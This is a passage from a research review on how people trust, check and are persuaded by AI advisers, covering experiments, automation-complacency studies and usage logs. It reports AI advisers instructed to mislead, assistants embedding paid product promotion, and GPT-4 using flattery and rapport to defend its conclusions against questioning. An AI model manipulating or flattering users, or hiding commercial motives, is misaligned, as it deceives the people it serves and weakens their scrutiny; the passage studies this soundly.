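| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
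| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 3, the helpful adviser was three times as successful as the unhelpful one when students received feedback. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser did slightly better, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

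### How far good advice builds trust

Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the adviser at first and defer to it once it had proved accurate. They conclude instead that trust started high and fell only when participants learned of errors. In Experiment 2, success did not change systematically over the conversations in any group. In Experiment 4, the AI adviser won 83% of its disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record.

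Their conclusion fits the first two experiments well, but those experiments left little room for trust to increase persuasion. If an adviser with no confirmed record already succeeds 89% of the time, more trust can add at most 11 percentage points. Experiment 3 left more room, and its results look different. Without feedback, the adviser persuaded 44% of students across both groups. With feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 67% and the unhelpful one 21%, so confirmed successes raised persuasion by about as much as confirmed errors lowered it.

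The planned tests did not include the comparison between the two groups with a helpful adviser, 67% with feedback and 38% without, but with roughly 50 students in each group, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Besides building trust, feedback may have made students doubt their next confident answer, whoever was advising them, because it told each student that two of her confident answers had been wrong. But students with the unhelpful adviser were told the same about their own answers, and they became much harder to persuade.

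A planned test in Experiment 4 found no significant increase in trust. When the AI adviser had been right up to the last conversation, its success rate rose only from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last. The researchers later recognised that this comparison was unfair, because the adviser was right in most of the first conversations but only half of the last ones, and right answers are easier to argue for. When they used the mixed group's first conversations as the baseline, the success rate rose from 74% to 90%, which was just significant. With another reasonable baseline, the increase was not significant.

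The experiments show that people rely heavily on an AI adviser they have just met. Good advice probably increases that reliance if people know it was correct, at least when they have reason to resist, but it has no detectable effect if nobody confirms it. A user planning a trip could therefore be easier to persuade with a sales pitch after finding that the quoted fare exists than after getting ten plausible suggestions she never checks.

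### One-line hints and human advisers

A record of good advice could make people easier to persuade by building something like a personal relationship, or by teaching them that the adviser's answer is usually right, as they might learn to rely on a thermometer. To compare these possibilities, Jones and colleagues gave some students in Experiment 3 a single line stating which answer was correct, with no reasons and no chance to reply.

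The hints persuaded far fewer students than conversation did (17% against 42% overall), but they also worked better after a good record. With feedback, a helpful record raised success over an unhelpful one by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 points for hints. Odds give a fairer comparison because hints were so much weaker to begin with. Calculated from the percentages in the table, a good record multiplied the odds of success by about eight in conversation and about five for hints, and the researchers' own model found no significant difference between the two effects. The change in students' confidence gave only marginal evidence that a record mattered more in conversation. People evidently don't need rapport to learn whom to follow, though conversation may strengthen the effect.

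In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers told both kinds of adviser to argue for an assigned answer. The participants were adults recruited online, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Having been right every time, rather than half the time, raised the AI adviser's success rate on the last question from 55% to 90%. For human advisers, the rates were 45% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

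The thermometer account doesn't explain this result on its own, because a reliable sign should be equally useful whoever provides it. The human advisers may have seemed less reliable because they explained right answers badly. When they argued for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human adviser claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Participants thought the helpful human and AI advisers had been wrong about equally often, but they rated the AI as more reliable. An assistant that explains its answers fluently may therefore get more credit than a person for the same amount of correct advice.

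### Rejecting an answer but still trusting the adviser

If past help makes people scrutinise less, they should become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as distracted students became worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record did not determine whether it was now right. In these, AI advisers persuaded participants 81% of the time when their answer was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who had been 50% confident in their own answer were persuaded almost as often by wrong answers as by right ones, with a gap of about 1 point. The gap was about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

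The researchers expected an adviser's errors to make people examine its next claim more carefully, which should have widened the gap for the unhelpful adviser. The gap did not widen in Experiment 1, and when measured by changes in confidence, it was smaller for the unhelpful adviser than for the helpful or mixed ones. Each comparison involved only about 80 participants, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that learning of errors made people better judges of an argument. Participants may just have discounted whatever the adviser told them, including when it was right.

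Without feedback, students noticed some of the adviser's errors but did not discount its later claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so students often rejected its false claims. Yet students who had rejected an adviser's false claims were no less persuaded by it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

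Even people who judged the adviser unreliable did not always act on that judgment. Students in Experiment 1 rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still took its side in 61% of final conversations. They also could not tell that it had been instructed to mislead them, and thought honest mistakes were about equally likely. Similarly, a user who catches an assistant making a false claim about an insurer may correct the claim, blame a glitch, and trust the next recommendation as much as before.

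Willingness to think hard may matter more than knowledge in resisting persuasion. In the three experiments with students, those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but those who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were not. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that resisting persuasion in these conversations took effort.

### A quiz in which the AI lost influence

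Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also observed people who faced the same AI persuader several times. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for persuading them. For each question, the partner argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong half the time on average. The researchers told participants that the partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might or might not be helpful.

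Overall, 67.5% of participants' answers matched the one Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude led by about 13 percentage points on the first question. Its success rate then fell by about one point with each further question while the human persuaders' rate stayed level, which implies a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. In a second study, DeepSeek v3's success rate fell at a similar pace.

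Most of the decline occurred when the AI argued for wrong answers. Claude's success in persuading participants of wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. Participants who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less afterwards (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). For human persuaders, the difference was negligible. Liu and colleagues infer that participants learned to discount the AI's arguments after seeing evidence that it was unreliable.

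They also consider repetition as an explanation. Another language model rated both AI persuaders as far more repetitive in style than the humans, and people may have begun to recognise the repeated devices as persuasion tactics, which would mean their persuasion knowledge grew within a single session. But repetition alone should also have made arguments for right answers less persuasive, and the decline there was small enough to be due to chance. None of these analyses was preregistered, so both explanations remain tentative.

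The often-wrong AI became less successful over time, as did the mixed adviser in Experiment 1, which won 77% of its disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. If quiz takers could see the correct answers as they went along, the two studies show much the same thing. If they had only their own knowledge, the quiz would be evidence that people can learn to distrust an AI without feedback, which the students in Experiments 2 and 3 did not do. Paying participants for accuracy, or asking ten questions instead of five, could explain that difference.

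In either case, the AI in the quiz made frequent errors, so the quiz does not test the effect of a long run of good help. An assistant that plans a trip competently and recommends one insurer for commercial reasons gives users few errors to learn from, so there is no reason to expect its influence to fade as Claude's did.

### Warmth and tailoring

Users may also trust an assistant because it is friendly or seems to know them. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read an expert assessment recommending a budget to cover the risks of a proposed flood barrier in Harborview, an invented city. They decided whether to approve the budget, rated their confidence in the experts, and then asked an assistant based on GPT-5.4 about the project. The assistant gave everyone the same prepared arguments that the experts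 had exaggerated the risks.

The researchers varied only the presentation. A warm assistant praised the participant's question and added emojis. A tailored assistant referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and used analogies from them to explain the arguments. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale, and how many participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

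| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the assistant less persuasive, but adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. The small differences in decisions could easily be due to chance. Neither feature made participants trust the assistant more, possibly because they found even the neutral version fairly warm.

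Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references, meant to build trust, may have alerted participants to an attempt to persuade them. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and their added analogies contained no information about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. The separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length and ease of reading, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

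In transcripts from the quiz-question experiments, by contrast, Jones and colleagues found that an AI adviser had about two and a half times the odds of success when it flattered the participant in its opening message, even after they accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the adviser could choose when to flatter, so flattery was not randomly assigned. The warm assistant in the Harborview study drew its praise from three fixed greetings. People may respond well to praise that fits what they have just written but be put off when every answer starts with "Great question."

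The Harborview study did not vary past help, since the assistant had done nothing for participants before it began to argue. It is more useful as further evidence of how much people defer to an assistant they have just met. Of those who had approved the experts' budget, 57% changed their minds, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it moved towards the experts. No comparison group reconsidered without an assistant, so we can't tell how much of this change the assistant caused. Participants also had nothing at stake in the decision and no existing opinions about Harborview to defend.

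### From quiz questions to everyday help

The adviser that Jones and colleagues call helpful was accurate, but it did not do tasks for participants, such as planning a trip or writing a letter. Participants also had not brought problems of their own. If people feel grateful for useful work, or reluctant to interrupt an assistant while it is working, these experiments would not have detected it.

The earlier help and the later persuasion also involved the same kind of question. Being right about canoes and coin tosses is good evidence that an adviser knows the sort of thing the fifth question covers, whereas finding a good fare is much weaker evidence of skill with insurance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may become easier to influence after finding an AI accurate in some area, but their experiments can't show how far that trust extends to other areas.

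Other features of the experiments could have pushed the results in either direction. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, which probably made them more careful than ordinary users, since no assistant gives such a plain warning before recommending a product. But the researchers paid nothing for correct answers and used puzzles that few people feel strongly about, which probably made participants more willing to give way. Three of the four experiments used students at one American university, and the fourth, with older adults, gave all participants feedback. The finding that people fail to adjust without feedback therefore comes only from students.

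All five conversations took place in one sitting, and most lasted only a minute or two. Jones and colleagues warn that hundreds of conversations over months or years could have substantially different effects. Long-term users would have more chances to discover errors, but also more confirmed successes to remember, mainly from tasks where the result is easy to see. Participants in the experiments received feedback on every answer or on none, whereas regular users receive it on some answers and not others. They could therefore come to trust an assistant for good reasons and rely on it most where they cannot find out that it was wrong.

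## Experiments on checking AI advice under time pressure and workload

Whether people check an assistant's advice depends on more than how much they trust it, because checking takes time and attention that their work may need. The earliest clear evidence on this comes from research on machines rather than conversational assistants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiments on automation complacency compared people who supervised an automatic system while doing other work with people who only supervised it.

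### Supervising a machine with and without other work

Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. They missed more of these failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied, an effect that appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch for malfunctions, and they caught the failures efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied.

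People stopped watching a steady machine only when they also had something else to do. Later experiments with similar simulations replicated the main result.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review discusses the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that missing a failure doesn't prove someone watched too little. A person who divides her attention sensibly will look only occasionally at a machine that rarely fails, so she will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked and find that she looked less often. Similarly, accepting an assistant's recommendation unchecked doesn't prove complacency, because checking might have taken more time and effort than it was worth.

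### Puzzles with a chatbot that is often wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how often people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 together, and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 0.10, but it costs 0.05.

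A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it argue for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. In the first experiment, the 238 people with access to the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They solved 71.0% of puzzles when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, compared with 45.8% for people who had no chatbot. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

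Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused a wrong answer, because it argued for mistakes that people tend to make on these puzzles anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including those for which participants never opened the chat. If the chat had an effect only when participants opened it, it lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points. On this rough estimate, only about a third of the wrong answers that people followed replaced a right one. In the other cases, participants may have scrutinised the chatbot's answer just as little, but they would probably have been wrong without it.

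People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, adds that people who enjoy deep thinking rejected wrong answers more often. The paper itself reports only that these people consulted the chatbot less and solved more of the puzzles it got wrong; once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its answer.

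### A 30-second limit

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 people as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its answer when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its answer when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
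| Solved the puzzle, no chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people with a time limit did not open it more often or follow more of its wrong answers. Dolan accurately writes that reliance "remained strong" under the limit, but readers could easily mistake this for an increase.

As in the tuition experiment, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong answers is a better sign of scrutiny than either rate alone. People followed right answers 5.7 points more often than wrong ones without a time limit, but 4.9 points less often with one. This suggests that hurried people lost what little ability they had to tell good advice from bad, though the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

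The 30-second limit also made the chatbot harder to use, because participants had to read the puzzle, type a question, read the reply and enter an answer in that time. Some may have run out of time before copying what the chatbot told them, and the researchers counted a timeout as a wrong answer. If timeouts also counted as not following the advice, they could hide a greater willingness to accept it. With embedded persuasion, users don't have to spend time asking for the recommendation. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that time pressure makes people accept more bad advice, but it doesn't rule out such an effect for advice already on the screen.

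### Professionals working to a deadline

Two other experiments on time pressure also had mixed results. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. In 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct first estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts rely more on wrong advice and perform worse as a result.

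Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and how people used the help depended heavily on their general tendency to over-rely on it.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, found a clearer effect in longer work. They recruited 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. A language model estimated from recordings of each session how many steps the work would have taken without AI. If the developer took *n* steps and would otherwise have needed *m*, the offloading score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*. A developer who finished in 60 steps instead of 100 would score 0.4.

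The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour reused AI output directly in 25.6% of the interactions that the model labelled, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. The one-hour group also rejected output less often (15.6% against 22.8%). The two groups reported almost the same mental load, so the shorter deadline seems to have changed how developers worked without making the work feel much harder.

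This experiment provides limited evidence about time pressure because Padmakumar and colleagues designed it to test their score. They assumed that time pressure increases reliance, and took the higher scores in the one-hour group as a sign that the score works. They cite Rosbach's experiment to support this assumption, but its results were mixed. Other measures, such as the share of code that came from the AI, did not differ significantly between the groups.

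Developers can also use more AI output without over-relying on it. A developer with one hour may be right to paste in working code that she would have rewritten if she had four. Developers with higher reliance scores tended to know less about how their finished program worked, but the overall correlation was weak (−0.145). It became stronger (−0.440) only when the researchers excluded a group who relied on AI and still understood their code well. Several developers in this group had used AI for features they did not know how to build themselves.

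### Advice that takes work to process

There is evidence that people accept less advice when the advice itself is tiring to process, so acceptance does not simply rise with burden. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people took less algorithmic advice when it was laborious to process. It also describes radiologists in two of three hospital departments who found an AI tool so demanding that they stopped using its recommendations.

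In one experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest savings or which credit card to choose. They chose an option, read the AI's advice and then kept or changed their choice. One group received advice on every decision, while the AI withheld it from the other group on two. The advice was always sound, but participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

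People who reported more mental burden accepted less advice on the last two decisions. The pattern over time was most noticeable among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. When their first choice was bad, those who received constant advice initially accepted the AI's correction 56.7% of the time, but later only 41.4%. Among those who sometimes received no advice, acceptance rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that self-rated experts tire of comparing each piece of advice with their own judgment.

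The evidence for this is tentative. The decline under constant advice was only marginally significant, and participants reported their burden after making all the decisions, so some may have found the advice tiring because they had disagreed with it. The AI that always gave advice also sometimes recommended switching from one good option to another, which could irritate people, though the researchers found no sign that such disagreements caused the decline.

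These results are consistent with those on time pressure if tired people choose whatever takes the least effort. In the financial experiment, participants had already made a choice, and the screen filled it in for them, so ignoring the advice was easier than accepting it. For a developer with an hour left and no code of her own, accepting the assistant's suggestion is easier. The same is true for the traveller in Lisbon if the assistant has already put a policy in her itinerary, because removing it means finding another insurer or deciding to go without. Load could therefore make embedded persuasion more effective when the assistant sets the default and less effective when the user already has a preference.

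### When the reply itself creates the load

An assistant's replies can create task load, just as a deadline or a second task can. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 34 finance professionals who had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer using ChatGPT. The professionals' prompts averaged 34 words, and ChatGPT's replies averaged 404. To check a reply of that length, a user has to find the claims in it, decide which ones matter and look those up.

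The researchers estimated two kinds of load from the transcripts: intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the task, and extraneous load, which comes from how the conversation presents information, for example when a reply switches between subjects. Extraneous load was associated with lower-quality work about three times as strongly as intrinsic load. It was also associated with greater use of AI-generated content in the final reports, which fits the idea that people accept more when a conversation becomes hard to follow. But using that content was associated with better work, so the professionals were not simply copying bad material.

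Of the specific conversation features, task switching was the strongest predictor of low quality. It includes the assistant bringing up parts of the valuation that the user had not asked about. A recommendation for insurance in the middle of a travel plan is a similar interruption, which the user has to deal with before returning to her budget. The study was observational, so professionals may have had more confused conversations because they were already struggling. Lepine and colleagues also calculated load from the text instead of measuring what people felt.

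Dense replies can also be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Models were more persuasive when their messages contained more facts and evidence. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that increased persuasiveness tended to reduce accuracy.

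A more persuasive message could therefore give the reader more claims to check and a greater chance that some are false. People may have been persuaded because they couldn't check everything, but they may also have followed all the arguments and found them convincing, or treated the number of facts as a sign of expertise. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the claims the same and vary how long participants had to check them.

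### When a check is worth the time

Leaving advice unchecked can be sensible. Suppose the chance that a piece of advice is wrong is *p*, an uncorrected error costs *L* minutes, and a check takes *c* minutes and always finds the error. The check is worth making if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

In an example with invented numbers, the assistant has a 5% chance of giving the traveller the wrong metro line, which would delay her by 20 minutes. The expected delay is one minute, so a two-minute check isn't worth it. The check would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeded 10%, or 20% if the check found only half of all errors.

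Checking can become worthwhile if the assistant has an interest in what it recommends. Suppose an assistant that promotes an insurer has a 30% chance of recommending a policy that leaves the user worse off by the equivalent of 20 minutes. The expected loss is six minutes, so a two-minute check is well worth making. The table adds two more cases: a deadline that makes each minute worth three ordinary ones, and a long reply with 20 separate claims.

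| Situation | Chance of an error | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 5% | 1 minute | 2 minutes | No |
| Assistant has an interest | 30% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| The same, close to a deadline | 30% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | Break-even |
| Long reply with 20 ordinary claims | 5% for each | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | No |

The traveller usually doesn't know whether the assistant has an interest. If she thinks the probability is *q*, her estimate of the chance of bad advice is 5% + 25% × *q*, which exceeds the 10% threshold once *q* is above 20%. If it never occurs to her that the assistant might have an interest, she will treat the insurance like the metro line and leave it unchecked, even if she has plenty of time. The hidden-motive explanation therefore predicts too little checking even when users have enough mental capacity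 to check.

If errors in the long reply are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of its 20 claims is wrong, but checking them all still isn't worth the effort. The traveller needs a reason to check one particular claim rather than the other 19. A disclosure attached to the insurance passage could give her that reason, but a general warning that the assistant makes mistakes would not.

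Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, make a similar argument about people who can either accept an AI's answer or work one out themselves. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> be the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* the cost of the person's effort, *γ* the reward for a right answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. A rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

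*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

If the effort of working out an answer herself costs 2 pence, and a right answer is worth 10 pence more than a wrong one, someone with an 80% chance of being right should accept advice that is right only 60% of the time. She would be right more often on her own, but the expected gain would not exceed the cost of the effort. Holstein and colleagues call this over-reliance because she could have made a better decision, though they accept that it isn't irrational.

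Both calculations assume that people know how often the assistant is wrong, but in practice they have to learn this. In the quiz-question experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without outside feedback did not adjust to an adviser's errors. A user can therefore weigh the trade-offs sensibly and still check too little because her estimate of *p* is too low.

### Rewards and feedback

These calculations imply people should check more when being right is worth more to them. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Another 212 received neither the reward nor the feedback.

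With rewards and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% vs. 87.6%). They were probably better at judging the answers, since general distrust would have led them to reject more right answers too. However, they still followed most of the wrong answers, and they solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

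The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because participants received both or neither. Feedback may also have taught them that the obvious answer to such puzzles is usually wrong, which would help them spot the chatbot's errors without making them more careful in general. Without a chatbot, people who received both solved 21.8 percentage points more of the puzzles than people who received neither, so much of the benefit did not come from how they treated advice.

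Holstein and colleagues tested rewards for working without the AI. They asked 180 people to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images within five minutes. For each image, participants saw an AI's suggestion and could accept it or choose from 16 categories themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had worked out the answer themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had worked out the answer themselves when the AI was unsure.

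The standard group accepted 50.5% of suggestions, compared with 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% in the standard group, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. The researchers report these differences in accuracy as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to detect with 60 people per group.

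Some participants also chose to solve an image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the bonus. With the flat bonus, 45.4% of responses fitted this pattern, compared with 17.3% in the standard group, though some of these people may have honestly agreed with the AI. Paying people to do without advice can evidently change how often they accept it without improving their decisions. The targeted bonus is also limited outside the laboratory because it requires someone to know where the AI is likely to be wrong.

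### Making people stop and think

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which require users to think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. For each task, the AI showed a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

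Participants first judged whether the draft was ready to use. One group then had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed, and a third did both. The remaining participants just clicked a button to continue. Everyone then judged the draft again.

Naming assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Also answering the what-if question brought no further benefit. Yet participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so user preference may be a poor guide to which prompts work. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar conflict in an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating.

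This kind of prompt seems well suited to busy users because it directs their attention to one step instead of the whole answer. But participants in the experiment were asked to review the plan and could earn a bonus for good feedback. Someone who wants to finish booking a trip may choose the first option listed and move on. A company whose assistant earns commission from insurers would also have little reason to interrupt a sale with a question about the plan's assumptions.

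### Why factual errors are only a partial stand-in for persuasion

Researchers plant errors so they can count how many people accept a wrong answer. But there is often no correct answer to compare a persuasive recommendation with. As in the book study, the assistant may persuade through how it treats the other options, so the traveller could check every claim about the insurer and find nothing wrong. More time would help her only if she used it to look for alternatives.

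The experiments may also overstate the problem. Shaw and Nave's study used puzzles designed to tempt people into a particular mistake, and its chatbot was wrong about half the time. A promoted policy may be adequate, and someone who accepts it unchecked may lose only a few euros. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and not a full account of how people use AI.

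Factual errors and promotion also differ in where they occur. The researchers chose where to put the errors or left it to chance, so no error was placed for anyone's gain. A company can place a promotion where users are least likely to check, such as late in a long plan, on a minor purchase or just before a deadline. A user who has learned from experience how often the assistant gets train times wrong would then misjudge how likely it is to be wrong about the insurance.

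Not all of the remedies apply to promotion, either. Rewards and feedback require someone who knows the right answer. Questioning a plan's assumptions is more promising because a user can ask why a step is there without knowing the correct plan. The plan with irrelevant steps in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to embedded persuasion, but they did not design the study to compare types of error, and nobody stood to profit from the extra steps.

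## Records of real use and users' own accounts

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the task and participants knew they were in a study. Records of ordinary use show how people treat an assistant while doing their own work. But researchers don't control what the assistant tells these users, and the records seldom show whether the assistant was right.

### Questioning finished work

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 on the website of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It excluded small talk and conversations with only one exchange. A Claude model judged which of 11 behaviours each conversation contained, all of which Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. Three of them are forms of scrutiny: pointing out missing context, checking facts, and asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

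In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were less likely than users in the others to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points). But they were more likely to clarify their goal (14.7 points) and specify a format (14.5 points).

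These gaps are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Combining the report with Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the rates for two of the behaviours. Users pointed out missing context four times as often in conversations where they refined Claude's work as in those where they did not, a difference of 17.1 percentage points. If *r* is the lower rate, then 4*r* − *r* = 17.1, so *r* is 5.7%. The same method gives the other figures in the table, which are approximate.

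| Conversations | Pointed out missing context | Questioned the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without an artifact | 21% | 16% |
| With an artifact | 16% | 13% |
| Without refinement | 6% | 3% |
| With refinement | 23% | 18% |

When Claude produced an artifact, users were about a quarter less likely to point out missing context and about a fifth less likely to question Claude's reasoning. The sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But in every kind of conversation, most users did neither, so the drop in visible scrutiny was fairly small in absolute terms.

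Anthropic suggests that users may assume work is finished because it looks finished, which would fit the account of automation complacency. They may also test it where Anthropic can't see, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Running code is usually a better test than asking Claude to explain it, so some of the users who seem least careful may be checking Claude's work most thoroughly.

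Another possibility is that people ask for artifacts more often in work where facts matter less, such as designing a web page. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users point out missing context in 25% of conversations about factual matters and 10% of those about design, whether or not Claude produces an artifact. If three quarters of ordinary conversations are about factual matters, but only two fifths of those with artifacts are, the overall rates will be 21.25% for ordinary conversations and 16% for those with artifacts. This reproduces almost the whole gap, even though artifacts don't make any user in the example less careful.

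#### Follow-up requests

Users refined Claude's work in 85.7% of conversations, building on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first answer and moving on. They were much more likely to scrutinise it in these conversations, as the table shows. Staying in a conversation could make people more critical, but part of the association may come from how refining and scrutinising are defined. A traveller who writes "you forgot that my sister is coming too" is both pointing out missing context and refining the plan. Longer conversations also give users more chances to show any behaviour at least once, and Anthropic warns that a third factor, such as task complexity, could explain the link.

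Users also refined artifacts more often than other work, by 9.7 points. If refinement had been associated with scrutiny as strongly as usual, conversations with artifacts would have had about 1.7 points more complaints about missing context (9.7% of 17.1), but they had 5.2 points fewer. Much of this refinement may consist of requests such as a shorter introduction or a different column order, which take effort but don't test whether the content is right. Petty and Cacioppo's distinction between effort and scrutiny applies here too.

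The index doesn't identify persuasive passages, so it can't show whether users treat them differently from the rest of Claude's work. Its sample probably also includes many early adopters who are comfortable with AI. If the same pattern holds for recommendations, the Lisbon traveller would be slightly less likely to ask why that insurer was chosen when the policy appears in a neatly formatted itinerary.

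### Asking the assistant to check itself

A user who does ask that question gets another answer from the same assistant. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick of what happened when management consultants did this with GPT-4. The researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

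When the consultants asked for clarification or justification, GPT-4 first gave more statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user, such as agreeing with a consultant's assessment or using "we" as though they had reached the recommendation together. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

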